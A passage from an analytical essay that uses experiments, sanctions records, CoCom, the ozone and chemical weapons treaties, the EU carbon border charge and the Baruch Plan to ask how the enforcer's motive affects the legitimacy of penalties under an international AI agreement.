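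Alam and Rai then tested two remedies. The first was a perfect record. In an experiment with 994 people, they programmed the punisher to fine everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but the gap between paid and unpaid punishers did not close. The second was a rule, announced in advance, that the punisher could fine only people who kept the money. Under this rule, paid and unpaid punishers obtained about the same amount of sharing. The rule both protected people who shared and told everyone what the fines were for, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Still, the result gives some support to a clause in an AI agreement that permits penalties only after inspectors confirm a breach. A distrusted enforcer might gain more from accepting such a limit than from years of good conduct.

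Alam and Rai also found that people who imagined deciding how to split the money, and so facing a possible fine, trusted the punisher less than people who imagined hoping for a share, with average ratings of 2.52 and 2.89. Everyone in that experiment had a paid punisher in mind, so the result concerns the respondent's position, not the punisher's motive. When Alam and Rai compared paid and unpaid punishers, the trust ratings were 3.20 and 3.42, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Payment had a clearer effect on how people saw the game's purpose. With a paid punisher, 72% thought it was to earn as much as possible, compared with 53% with an unpaid one.

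Given the gap between the two positions, an enforcer may look trustworthy to the states it protects and untrustworthy to the target, even if both know the same facts. The people hoping for a share were also poor judges of what would help them. When given a choice, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who picked a paid punisher with the power to impose the larger fine could expect to earn $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher.

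People also retaliate more against a punisher they suspect of an ulterior motive. Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis (2023), in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, compared punishment by the victim of an offence with the same punishment by an unaffected third party. Victims were 66.3% more likely to provoke retaliation. This complicates enforcement of any AI agreement, because every state has a stake, whether the fear is of a rival's dominance or of shared catastrophe. An inspectorate, or a group of states with no AI lead to protect, may come closest to being a neutral punisher.

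The punisher's manner also has some influence. In four studies with 1,189 participants, reported in *Making sense of punishment*, de Vel-Palumbo, Twardawski and Gollwitzer (2023) found that when a punisher communicates the penalty respectfully, offenders are more likely to think the punisher wants to repair the relationship and less likely to suspect self-interest or a wish to do harm. Showing respect takes little effort, so it is useful to a sincere enforcer, but an insincere one can do it just as easily.

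### Citizens of a state under sanctions

The stakes in these games were small. Nosenzo and colleagues paid out the game's earnings to only one participant in twenty, and the average participant took home £2.60. A government deciding whether to abandon a training run has to weigh its security and intelligence reports, and its factions may disagree about both. Survey experiments on sanctions are closer to this situation because they ask citizens about penalties on their own country. They measure the views of the public rather than the government, but a leader who can rally the public against an outside enemy has less reason to give in.

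A study in Venezuela comes closest to the contrast between the two AI fears. *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (Sejersen, 2020) varied how the United States justified its sanctions. According to the summary in *In defense of international sanctions*, by Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, Venezuelans were more likely to see the sanctions as legitimate when the justification was a widely accepted norm, such as human rights, than when it described Venezuela as a threat and appealed to no shared norm. The norm-based justification also made them less likely to rally behind their government. An enforcer that talks about a rival's lead sounds like the threat-based justification, while one that cites a rule against endangering everybody sounds more like the norm-based one, although it too is describing a threat.

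The design of a penalty can also affect how people respond to it. In *Severing the lifelines of tyranny*, Sejersen (2019) reports that sanctions on named individuals won more support among Venezuelan moderates and opposition supporters than conventional sanctions did. A chip embargo would be hard to target so narrowly, since hospitals and universities use the same chips as a secret training run.

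Blauberger and colleagues ran their own experiment in March 2023, with 2,000 people each in Hungary and Poland. At the time, the European Union was accusing both governments of violating its values and had already frozen €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding. In what is called a conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of hypothetical sanctions packages that varied at random in six respects. In both countries, they preferred sanctions for attacks on judicial independence to sanctions for misusing EU money or discriminating against LGBTQI people. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Bulgaria, respondents preferred sanctions for misusing EU money. A justification that works in one target state may therefore fail in another.

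These "justifications" were accusations, each describing a different offence by the target. The experiment therefore shows which offences people think deserve a penalty, but it did not vary the EU's motive. A better proxy for even-handedness was whether the accusation came from an annual report on all member states or from a special report on the respondent's own country. If people resent selective enforcement, the annual report should have done better. The detailed results show no difference, although the paper's conclusion describes a preference for equal treatment. The chance to appeal to a court helped somewhat in Poland and hardly at all in Hungary.

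A Polish experiment on a real penalty produced even more null results. The EU's Court of Justice had fined Poland €1 million a day because it would not suspend a disciplinary chamber that pursued judges over the content of their rulings. In July 2022, Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues asked 1,200 Poles whether they supported the sanctions, whether the sanctions were justified, and whether Poland should obey and pay (*Enforcement and public opinion*, 2025). The researchers combined the answers into a 1-to-7 index of perceived legitimacy. A control group read only the facts of the case, and five other groups also read one argument each.

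| Argument added to the facts | Change in perceived legitimacy (1 to 7 scale) |
|---|---|
| Most Poles value the rule of law and independent courts | +0.29 |
| The procedure was fair | −0.05 |
| The procedure was unfair | −0.08 |
| The fines could push Poland out of the EU | −0.08 |
| The EU could use the same penalties to defend other norms | −0.16 |

Only the first argument came close to having a detectable effect (p = 0.08). The effect was larger, 0.39, among respondents who passed a comprehension test, and it came from people who were already inclined to accept the sanctions. In the full sample, it shrank to 0.10 once the researchers controlled for party support and attitudes to the EU.

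The null result for unfair procedure matters most here, because complaining that enforcement is unequal or politicised is close to accusing the punisher of an ulterior motive. The complaint did not reduce legitimacy overall, though it may have among voters for the parties that had pushed through the court changes or opposed the fines (p = 0.06). With only about 200 people per group, the experiment could have missed an average effect of around 0.3 points. People's existing attitudes mattered far more. Those who felt exclusively Polish or cared little about the rule of law rated the sanctions about two points lower than the rest.

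Prior experience with the punisher may explain why motive mattered in the laboratory but not in the Polish experiment. B had no history with A and could infer the motive only from the payoffs. By July 2022, Poles had lived with the court dispute for four years, and one more paragraph could hardly change their opinion of the EU. Reactions to the first penalty under a new AI agreement might be easier to influence, at least until governments and the press had shaped public opinion.

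Evidence on whether sanctions backfire is mixed. Blauberger and colleagues cite work by Grossman and others that found a strong backlash in Israel, and a study by Frye that found no rally behind the government in Russia. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China in which US protectionism reduced support for trade, with similar results for cooperation on technology. Some respondents wanted to retaliate against the United States alone, while others turned against trade more generally. The experiments did not vary the reason for the American measures, so they cannot show whether a better reason would have softened the response. They do suggest that an embargo that looks protectionist could reduce the target's interest in other agreements, including those with states that took no part in the embargo.

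### Who stands behind the penalty

A larger coalition may not look more legitimate to its target, even when people doubt a single enforcer's motive. Blauberger and colleagues expected wider support to help, and told respondents that 15, 20 or 25 of the EU's 27 governments backed the sanctions. Hungarians and Poles liked the package most with 20 backers and least with 25, and Bulgarians responded in nearly the same way. The researchers suggest that near-unanimity made people feel their country was being cornered, but this is a guess made after the fact.

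The result looks different when people are choosing rules instead of facing a penalty. In 2024, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv asked 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China to choose between proposed AI agreements (*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*). Respondents favoured agreements with many participating countries and preferred some forms of enforcement to none. In all six countries, they also preferred proposals drafted under UN leadership. People may well like belonging to a large coalition but dislike facing one. A state that joined an agreement and later broke it would first belong to the coalition and then face it.

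UN leadership may appeal to people partly because they distrust the alternatives. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that public trust in the actors who might govern AI tends to follow geopolitical rivalries, though people who saw AI as beneficial and supported international cooperation were more trusting even of rivals. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international to national AI regulation. Support was weaker in the two countries that matter most, with Chinese respondents preferring national regulation and Americans having no clear preference. None of these studies tested whether UN approval would make a target's public more willing to accept a penalty.

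Endorsement from inside the target state may matter more. In Poland, respondents favoured a sanctions package more when domestic opposition parties supported it than when those parties resisted it or were divided. In both Poland and Hungary, respondents preferred sanctions that began with complaints from their own civil society groups to those that began with an EU report. For an AI embargo, the equivalent would be a warning from the target's own scientists that the training run was dangerous. Such a warning is much less plausible in a country where scientists can't criticise the government.

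*Punishment Among Allies*, based on experiments in Germany and the Netherlands, reports that support for EU sanctions depended on whether people expected them to work, whether they agreed with the policy at stake, and whether the target was their own country. People who wanted sanctions thought less of the EU's authority when it did not impose them. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, argues that voters prefer compromise when a harsh response looks costly, and toughness when they worry more about the long-run effects of giving way. Fear of an AI catastrophe could push voters in coalition states towards toughness, but only if they believed in the danger.

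### An experiment on the two fears

No published experiment appears to compare fear of dominance with fear of catastrophe as reasons for punishing a breach of an AI agreement. The closest one is described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter in a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. It used three short messages about an AI arms race. One urged the United States to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on the good of humanity. American respondents then said whether they wanted more investment in military AI and whether they wanted cooperation with China.

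Most of the messages had little effect. The exception was the warning that quoted Musk, which reduced support for military investment by 27%, while the warning that quoted Hawking had no clear effect. If the wording or the messenger matters that much, a single pair of messages would be a poor test of the two fears. The catastrophe in these messages was also a war between states, not a loss of control over AI. The respondents lived in the country likely to do the enforcing, so their answers could not show how a target country would react.

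The laboratory games do not fill the gap either, because they compare selfish punishers with unselfish ones. A government that fears catastrophe is also protecting itself, though from a danger that the target shares. To test whether sharing the danger matters, the game would need a punisher who gains from stopping B in both versions, but for different reasons.

Suppose three players, A, B and C, each hold £8. B can run a project that raises B's own payoff to £12 but has a 25% chance of wiping out the earnings of everyone exposed to it. In the dominance version, the experimenter protects A from the wipe-out, but A loses £2 to B's advance if the project goes ahead. In the catastrophe version, A loses nothing to B's advance but is exposed to the wipe-out along with B and C. The project leaves A with £6 in the first version and an average of £6 in the second, so A has the same amount to gain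 from stopping it. B's payoffs are the same in both versions. The project is worth £9 to B on average, or £8.25 if A attaches a £1 fee, so B would profit by going ahead even with the fee. If B complied more often in the catastrophe version, the shared danger would be the likely reason.

A survey experiment could then apply the contrast to states. Respondents would read about the breach described earlier, a secret training run followed by a chip embargo, with their own country as the violator. The embargo, including its cost and length, would be the same for everyone. The experiment would vary whether the enforcer said it feared the country's dominance or a shared catastrophe, and whether it continued its own AI programme or halted it under inspection. Respondents would say what they thought the enforcer's real motive was, whether it had a right to act, and whether their government should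 comply. A parallel version for third states would describe a breach by another country and ask whether the respondents' own country should join the embargo, stay out or sell to the target.

The question about motive is necessary because a warning about AI may not have its intended effect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that, in a survey of nine countries, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Some respondents might take "this technology could destroy us all" as a reason for their own country to build it first.

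The answers in the Polish survey had a standard deviation of 1.95 points. With that much variation, the study would need about 1,300 people in each of the four groups, or 5,300 per country, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point change in the effect of the enforcer's stated fear due to a halt by the enforcer. A smaller study with current and former trade and defence officials could check whether they respond as the public does.

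If people judge an enforcer's motive mainly by its conduct, a halt by the enforcer should increase legitimacy whichever fear it states, and citing catastrophe should help little while it keeps building. If words are enough, citing catastrophe should help even without a halt. Respondents might also judge all four versions by how they already felt about the enforcer, as many Poles seem to have done with the EU, in which case the choice of enforcer would matter more than the reason it gave.

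## Sanctions records and treaty trade measures: which coalitions held

A government that joins an embargo gives up trade, whereas a survey respondent can support one without giving anything up. Historical records show which governments accepted that loss, how long they did so and who sold to the target instead, but they isolate causes less well than experiments do.

### What the datasets record

Much of the statistical research uses a dataset called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, or TIES. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases. In each case, one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions against a single target. A measure counts only if the sender wants to change the target's policy, so a tariff that only protects domestic industry does not count. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only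 threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half the cases are pure trade disputes, and the United States was the main sender in about 48% of all cases.

For each case, TIES records the senders, the target, the dates, the type of sanction, the estimated costs, the outcome and whether an international organisation took part. It also sorts the issue in dispute into 15 categories. These describe the sender's demand rather than its motive, though "contain military behavior" and "deny strategic materials" suggest rivalry, and "improve environmental policies" suggests a shared danger. A government might demand an end to a weapons programme because the weapons endanger everybody or because the target is a rival, and the case would fall into the same category either way. TIES has no variable for the sender's motive, or for the motive that targets and third states perceived. The older dataset by Hufbauer,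 Schott and Elliott, which most earlier studies relied on, has neither variable.

Of the 186 non-trade cases between 2000 and 2005, 71 were American threats against states that had signed up to the International Criminal Court. The United States had not joined, and it wanted these states to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. Counting sanctions by category hides how these cases differ from the others. For a study of legitimacy, they are the opposite of mutual restraint, because a great power was using penalties to stay outside a rule that others had accepted.

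Researchers studying motive therefore need proxies, such as the choice of whom to punish. *Punishing the violators?* (Erickson 2019) uses states' economic sanctions to study "metanorms", or norms about enforcing norms, given that enforcement is often inconsistent. TIES alone cannot show how inconsistent enforcement is, because it leaves out violations that brought neither a threat nor a penalty. If sanctioning states cared only about the rule, similar violations should bring similar penalties whoever committed them. Penalties that varied with alliances or trade would suggest other motives, though a sincere enforcer might also spare a violator over which it had no leverage.

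Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* compares two motives for states to cooperate on sanctions, an instrumental one (making sanctions more effective) and a symbolic one (pleasing voters at home). Multilateral sanctions were more likely when the states involved had a record of keeping to past sanctions and had spent longer in the organisation coordinating them. Walentek takes this as support for the instrumental motive. But this doesn't help distinguish between the two AI fears, because a government with either fear would want its embargo to work.

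### Why larger coalitions do not always win

In the raw TIES figures, coalitions did better than lone senders: among the 1,024 cases with a known outcome, the target gave in at least partly to 51% of multilateral efforts and 31% of unilateral ones. Earlier studies had mostly found that cooperation didn't help, or even made success less likely. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner 2000) used the Hufbauer data for 1914 to 1990 to show that the effect of cooperation depends on whether an international organisation supports the coalition.

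His statistical model estimates how large a concession the target makes, given the level of cooperation, the economic damage and several other conditions. The table below combines his estimates with the average damage at each level of cooperation. It shows a coalition's chance of winning a concession that a lone sender would have a 50% chance of winning.

| Level of cooperation | No organisation behind the coalition | An organisation behind the coalition |
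|---|---|---|
| Minor | 36% | 37% |
| Modest | 12% | 67% |
| Significant | 9% | 85% |

The percentages are rough because an international organisation supported the sanctions in only 24 of the relevant episodes, and only ten episodes of any kind involved significant cooperation. Still, the contrast is large enough to show that a coalition's size is a poor guide to its strength.

Selection may be part of the reason, because states may form coalitions only for disputes that are hard to win. Suppose coalitions do better in both kinds of dispute, succeeding in 50% of minor ones and 20% of grave ones, while lone senders succeed in 40% and 10%. If coalitions take on only the grave disputes and lone senders only the minor ones, the records will show 20% success for coalitions and 40% for lone senders. A dispute over a forbidden training run would presumably be grave, so a low success rate for a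 coalition's embargoes would not prove that the coalition was useless.

Drezner looked for this effect and did not find it. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes, or between states that were already hostile, than in other cases. But these are crude measures of how much a target cares about an issue, and he acknowledges that nobody can observe resolve directly.

Selection can also make coalitions look more effective than they are, if states are more willing to join against a weak target with few friends. Some targets also give in before any penalty begins. If negotiated settlements count as successes, TIES contains 576 successes, 262 of which came at the threat stage. A dataset that leaves out threats will therefore overrepresent stubborn targets. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) examines the neglect of threats as one possible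 reason why studies of sanctions success disagree.

The political scientist Lisa Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, points out that if every state waits for another to take the lead, no sanctions follow and no dataset records the episode. This gap matters for comparing the two fears, because a shared danger gives each state a reason to leave sanctions to others. The records will therefore include shared dangers only where a state took the lead.

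A coalition may also fail because it is built on a principle and so cannot compromise. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the US government was worried about the distribution of energy resources, according to Drezner, but appealed to the United Nations on the ground that Iraq had violated Kuwait's sovereignty. The members of the Security Council could agree on that principle, but it also required them to reject an Iraqi offer to leave all of Kuwait except two islands. The episode suggests that an enforcer with mixed motives can still build a broad coalition if it can point to a rule that others value for their own reasons.

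The statistics do not show that this is a general pattern. Drezner recorded whether each dispute involved a claim of violated sovereignty, which is about as close as his data come to distinguishing defence of a shared rule from rivalry. Once he controlled for other factors, such claims did not significantly increase the chance of support from an international organisation or make disputes last longer. A simple comparison without those controls came closer to showing an effect on support (p = 0.066). The measure also includes every dispute over a colony, so it may be too broad to detect an effect.

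Drezner prefers the explanation that coalitions without an organisation fall apart. His main example is the American grain embargo of 1980, a response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced it, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of it. None approved of the invasion, and all thought they would benefit if the Soviet Union were punished. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

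Such collapses give a target reason to wait. Broad coalitions without an organisation's support cost their targets 3.3% of national product on average, compared with about 1% for a lone sender. The targets still conceded less, which fits Drezner's view that they expected the coalition to break up. Coalitions of modest size are weaker evidence for this view, because they did no more damage than a lone sender unless an organisation supported them. Smuggling or half-hearted participation could explain their failure just as well.

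An organisation can help by channelling payments to members that lose trade, as Jordan and Turkey did during the sanctions on Iraq. It also gives governments an answer to exporters who want the embargo to end, and it discourages members from quitting, because a state that leaves also damages the organisation. Drezner concludes that cooperation adds no legitimacy to sanctions, but his data measure what targets conceded, not what anybody believed about the senders' right to act. Some of the benefit he attributes to organisations may therefore come from legitimacy, which his tests could not separate from other causes.

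Formal approval of sanctions does not ensure enforcement if the members do not care about the danger. The Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions thirteen times in the 1990s, up from twice in all the decades before, according to Econlib. In many of these cases the major powers did not see the threat as a paramount concern, and they settled for a weakly enforced arms embargo. An AI treaty could also be weakly enforced if many governments signed it without believing in the danger.

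In 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, Martin found that other states cooperated more when the leading state's measures were costly to itself. She argues that a leader that has accepted heavy costs would be embarrassed to back out, so other states can rely on it. An enforcer that halted its own AI programme would be making a similar sacrifice that would be hard to attribute to self-interest. But causation could also run the other way, if leaders accept heavy costs because they already know that others will join.

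Martin's earlier book, *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), argues that many coalitions are products of coercion, in which the leading state uses persuasion, threats and promises to bring the others in. A government that joins under threat may privately agree with the target about the enforcer's motives. The number of states in an embargo therefore reflects how much pressure the enforcer can organise, and may be quite different from the number that think it has a right to act.

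### States that replace the lost trade

States outside a coalition can also undermine its sanctions by trading with the target. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, Early's study of 77 sanctions cases between 1950 and 1990, found that the sender's close allies were more likely than other states to take over this trade. His results fit commercial explanations better than ones based on power politics. States that share a rival will therefore not necessarily join the same embargo against it. An ally may even find sanctions-busting safer than a neutral state would, because it expects the sender to forgive it.

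Other states help the target for political reasons. The introduction to Early's *Busted Sanctions* separates trade from foreign aid, and gives Soviet support for Cuba as an example of aid. The enforcer's motive probably matters more to a political supporter than to a trader. A state that helps the target in order to weaken the enforcer might reconsider if the target's project also endangered its own population, whereas a firm that sells for profit may not care why the embargo exists. Either kind of help can defeat sanctions. Early writes in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets significant outside support.

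*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models trade under the recent sanctions on Russia between three players: the coalition that capped the price of Russian oil, Russia, and India and China combined as a single bystander. The bystander can act alone, cooperate with the coalition or side with Russia. The post-sanctions data best fit the bystander siding with Russia, which halves Russia's loss compared with the other two cases. The paper also argues that the coalition could have reduced Russia's welfare further by making the bystander a better offer. This suggests that the terms offered to India and China mattered as well as principle, although a trade model can't measure whether they thought the sanctions legitimate.

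Past relations between enforcer and target also seem to matter. In Drezner's data, targets that had been on friendly terms with the sender made larger concessions, and targets that moved away from the sender during the dispute made much smaller ones. This could be because targets see a rival's sanctions as an attack, or because they fear the rival will later exploit any concession, whatever its motive for the present demand.

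Hofer (2019), in *The Efficacy of Targeted Sanctions in Enforcing Compliance with International Law*, describes how a target's view of the sender's motive could lead it to resist. Sanctions stigmatise a target as well as penalise it. The target can accept the label and change its behaviour, accept the rule but deny breaking it, or embrace the label and try to discredit its accusers. Hofer expects resistance when the target rejects the rule or doubts the sender's moral authority. Double standards make this worse, because the target may conclude that the alleged wrong is a pretext and that it is really being punished for who it is. Third states that agree with the target may then help it evade the sanctions.

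Hofer's essay argues from examples and does not test its claim, but it identifies something the enforcer of an AI agreement could control, which is whether allies are held to the same rule. If the enforcer ignored an ally's forbidden run, the target and its potential suppliers would have evidence that the rule was a pretext.

### CoCom and the gas pipeline

An alliance that openly feared a rival ran the longest technology embargo of the last century. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses that members agreed not to sell freely to the communist bloc. It had no founding treaty and no power to punish members, and every member had to approve any exception.

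CoCom lasted until March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, which is evidence that fear of a rival's dominance can sustain a coalition. Each member had reason to fear better Soviet weapons, most depended on American protection, and the list of restricted goods covered items whose military use was fairly easy to see. American pressure also played a part. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and that year neutral Switzerland agreed to limit such exports.

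The members did not agree on a wider campaign to weaken the communist economies. Britain pressed for shorter lists, and the members cut them substantially in 1954. In 1957 Britain abandoned the restrictions that had made the embargo on China stricter than the one on the Soviet Union. Western Europe wanted trade with the East, and many of its governments thought it made war less likely.

The sharpest dispute concerned a pipeline that was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration barred American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 it extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that built turbines under American licences. France ordered companies on its territory to fulfil their contracts, and Britain used a law against foreign interference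 in trade to direct British firms to do the same. West Germany and Italy also supported their manufacturers. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the pipeline went ahead.

The Europeans also disapproved of martial law, but the embargo deprived them of contracts and gas while the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union. Reagan had ended the grain embargo in 1981, and in July 1982, during the dispute, he extended the American grain agreement with Moscow. Washington could argue that grain sales drained Soviet reserves of foreign currency while gas exports would add to them. To its allies, the United States seemed to have chosen a sanction that other countries would pay for.

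According to Drezner, the administration threatened its allies with a trade war. Martin notes that American firms were lobbying heavily for weaker sanctions and that members of Congress had introduced bills to end them, which suggests that Congress would not have supported a trade war. The threat was therefore not very credible. The pipeline embargo met neither of the conditions Martin thinks important, since the leader had protected its own farmers and no international organisation supported the measure.

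CoCom also offers evidence on whether a coalition against a rival overlooks an ally's breach. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The sales caused outrage in Washington when they became public in 1987, and Congress imposed import and procurement restrictions on the firms the following year. An ally's breach was clearly not overlooked when it helped the rival. But CoCom had no rule against allies building the same submarines themselves, which would be the closer equivalent of an allied laboratory carrying out a forbidden training run.

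CoCom did not depend on the Soviet Union regarding it as legitimate, which was never going to happen. No Soviet concession short of ceasing to be a rival would have ended the restrictions. They closely matched the dominance column of the earlier table, and they held for more than forty years among states that shared a rival. For AI, a similar embargo might hold if the few states that make advanced chips all feared the target, even if most of the world objected. It would be more fragile if one of those states thought the enforcer's fear was exaggerated.

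### Trade rules in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Two treaties against shared dangers used trade restrictions to attract members. The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

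| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | September 1987 | January 1993 |
| Entered into force | January 1989 | April 1997 |
| Trade with non-parties | Ban on importing the main controlled chemicals from 1990, and on exporting them from 1993 | Ban on Schedule 1 chemicals from 1997 and Schedule 2 chemicals from 2000; exports of Schedule 3 chemicals need an end-use certificate |
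| Exemption | Non-parties that show they meet the same limits | None for Schedules 1 and 2 |
| Parties | 198 | 193 |

Almost every state belongs to both treaties. Israel has signed the chemical weapons treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules weaken the incentive to free ride, because a state that stays out still benefits from the protection of the ozone layer but loses markets. The rules also become more effective as membership grows, because a trade ban may hurt the members most when few states belong but can isolate the remaining outsiders once nearly all do. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, is often cited as a state that joined partly to protect its exports.

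The terms of the ozone treaty also fit the catastrophe column of the earlier table. The United States and Western Europe, the largest producers of CFCs, had to cut their own output. Any state could join, and a state that stayed out could still avoid the trade ban by meeting the treaty's limits. An outsider did not have to become weaker, change its government or take a side in the Cold War.

Concessions, funding and commercial interests helped the Montreal Protocol's coalition hold, alongside shared danger and fair terms. Developing countries with low consumption received ten more years to comply. In 1990 the parties also agreed to create a fund to pay for the change, with a larger budget if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had supported international limits since 1986. It hoped to sell substitutes, and a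 worldwide rule would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. Substitutes then proved cheaper than many had expected, and some electronics firms saved money by replacing CFC solvents with water-based cleaning.

The trade bans took effect at the same time, so we can't tell from membership figures alone how much each cause contributed. But the timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that money mattered a great deal. An AI agreement might offer poorer states access to approved systems or computing power, but a government that wants the power a superintelligence might bring has no obvious harmless substitute for it.

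Similar qualifications apply to chemical weapons. Many armies doubted their military value, and states that gave them up could keep other weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States had already agreed in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because staying out would have restricted its exports. The treaty also required states with chemical weapons to destroy them under inspection, so the major powers could not keep weapons they denied to others. Mutual restraint can take decades to carry out, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile only in 2023.

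High membership shows that states accepted a treaty's rules, but the AI case concerns how to respond to a member that breaks them. The ozone treaty's best-known test of this came in 1995, when Russia warned that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties recommended international assistance and restricted where Russia could export the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions. Foreign donors later helped pay to close its CFC factories, and production stopped at the end of 2000. Enforcement therefore combined a limited penalty with funding, and Russia could comply without losing its place as a great power.

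The chemical weapons treaty had less success with Syria. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes, and handed over its declared stockpile. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution to impose sanctions. In 2021, the treaty's members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions.

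Syria is evidence against a simple link between a weapon's danger and support for enforcing a ban on it. Almost every government accepted the ban on chemical weapons, which also applied to the enforcers, yet Russia protected its ally, disputed the evidence and described the accusations as political. A chemical attack in Syria did not put Russians at risk, whereas an AI project that escaped control might. An ally that believed the warning would therefore have a stronger reason to stop protecting the violator.

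### The carbon border charge

The European Union cites a shared danger to justify its carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which it applies to imports from countries that have not agreed to it. Climate change threatens both the EU and those countries, as an uncontrolled AI system would. The charge covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023 and have owed payment for them since January 2026, although the first sales of certificates are due only in February 2027.

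The EU designed the charge to match what its own producers pay. European factories need permits for their emissions, and the price of an import certificate follows the price of those permits. Importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. European factories still receive some permits free, so importers pay for only a small share of emissions at first, and that share rises as the EU phases out free permits by 2034. On paper, this is close to mutual restraint, because the enforcer bears the same cost, the charge applies to friends and rivals, and the exporting country can reduce it by adopting its own carbon price.

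India, China and many other countries nevertheless reject the charge as protectionism. Leaders of the BRICS group, which also includes Brazil, Russia and South Africa, have called such charges discriminatory and described environmental concern as a pretext for them. In May 2025 Russia began a dispute over the charge at the World Trade Organization. These governments accept the danger of climate change but still attribute a commercial motive to the enforcer. Citing a shared catastrophe therefore does not guarantee that other countries will see enforcement as legitimate, even when the enforcer accepts a similar burden.

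Part of the suspicion comes from who benefits. The EU wants to prevent factories from moving to countries with weaker climate rules, which protects European jobs as well as the climate. It also keeps the revenue, much as the paid punishers in the experiments kept their bonuses. The ozone treaty, by contrast, sent money from richer parties to poorer ones. Returning the revenue to exporting countries for cleaner production would test fairly directly how much of the opposition comes from distrust of the EU's motive. Some opposition would probably remain, because a grant to a government does not restore the orders its steelmakers lost.

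Charging states the same carbon price can also be unfair when their circumstances differ. Europe industrialised before it priced carbon, and the UN climate convention of 1992 recognises that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". India can therefore argue that the charge puts the same burden on a country that has contributed far less to the problem per person. A limit on AI training could provoke the same complaint, because states that already have powerful systems would have benefited from them before the limit existed. A uniform limit would also keep latecomers permanently behind unless the leaders gave up their systems above it.

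Governments that reject Europe's carbon border charge may still adapt to it. India adopted a carbon trading scheme in 2023, and China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Both had domestic reasons to do so, but the changes could also reduce what their exporters owe. A penalty is more likely to influence a state that considers it illegitimate when compliance is cheap and lets the state keep the revenue. A state that stopped a major AI project would give up far more, so resentment of the penalty might matter more.

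The cases also differ in whether the targeted countries had agreed to the rule. The Paris climate agreement lets each country set its own target, and neither India nor China promised to match the European carbon price. A state that had joined an AI agreement and then broken it could not easily complain that outsiders had imposed the rule. States that had never joined could still make that complaint, and the draft by Scher and colleagues envisages possible sanctions against reluctant non-members.

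## Nuclear history: the Baruch Plan and the treaties that followed

India and China object to Europe's carbon charge even though European factories bear a similar cost. Nuclear agreements are harder to defend as legitimate, because the states that enforce them have usually kept the weapons they deny to others. The main exception was in 1946, when the United States offered to give up the bomb while it was the only country that had it.

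### What Baruch proposed

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a new body of twelve states. The plan is the closest precedent for an agreement on superintelligence because it addressed a danger to everyone, would have put the dangerous work under an international authority, and would have stopped any great power from shielding a violator from punishment. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the delegates that war harmed victors, losers and neutrals alike, and that no adequate defence against the new weapon existed.

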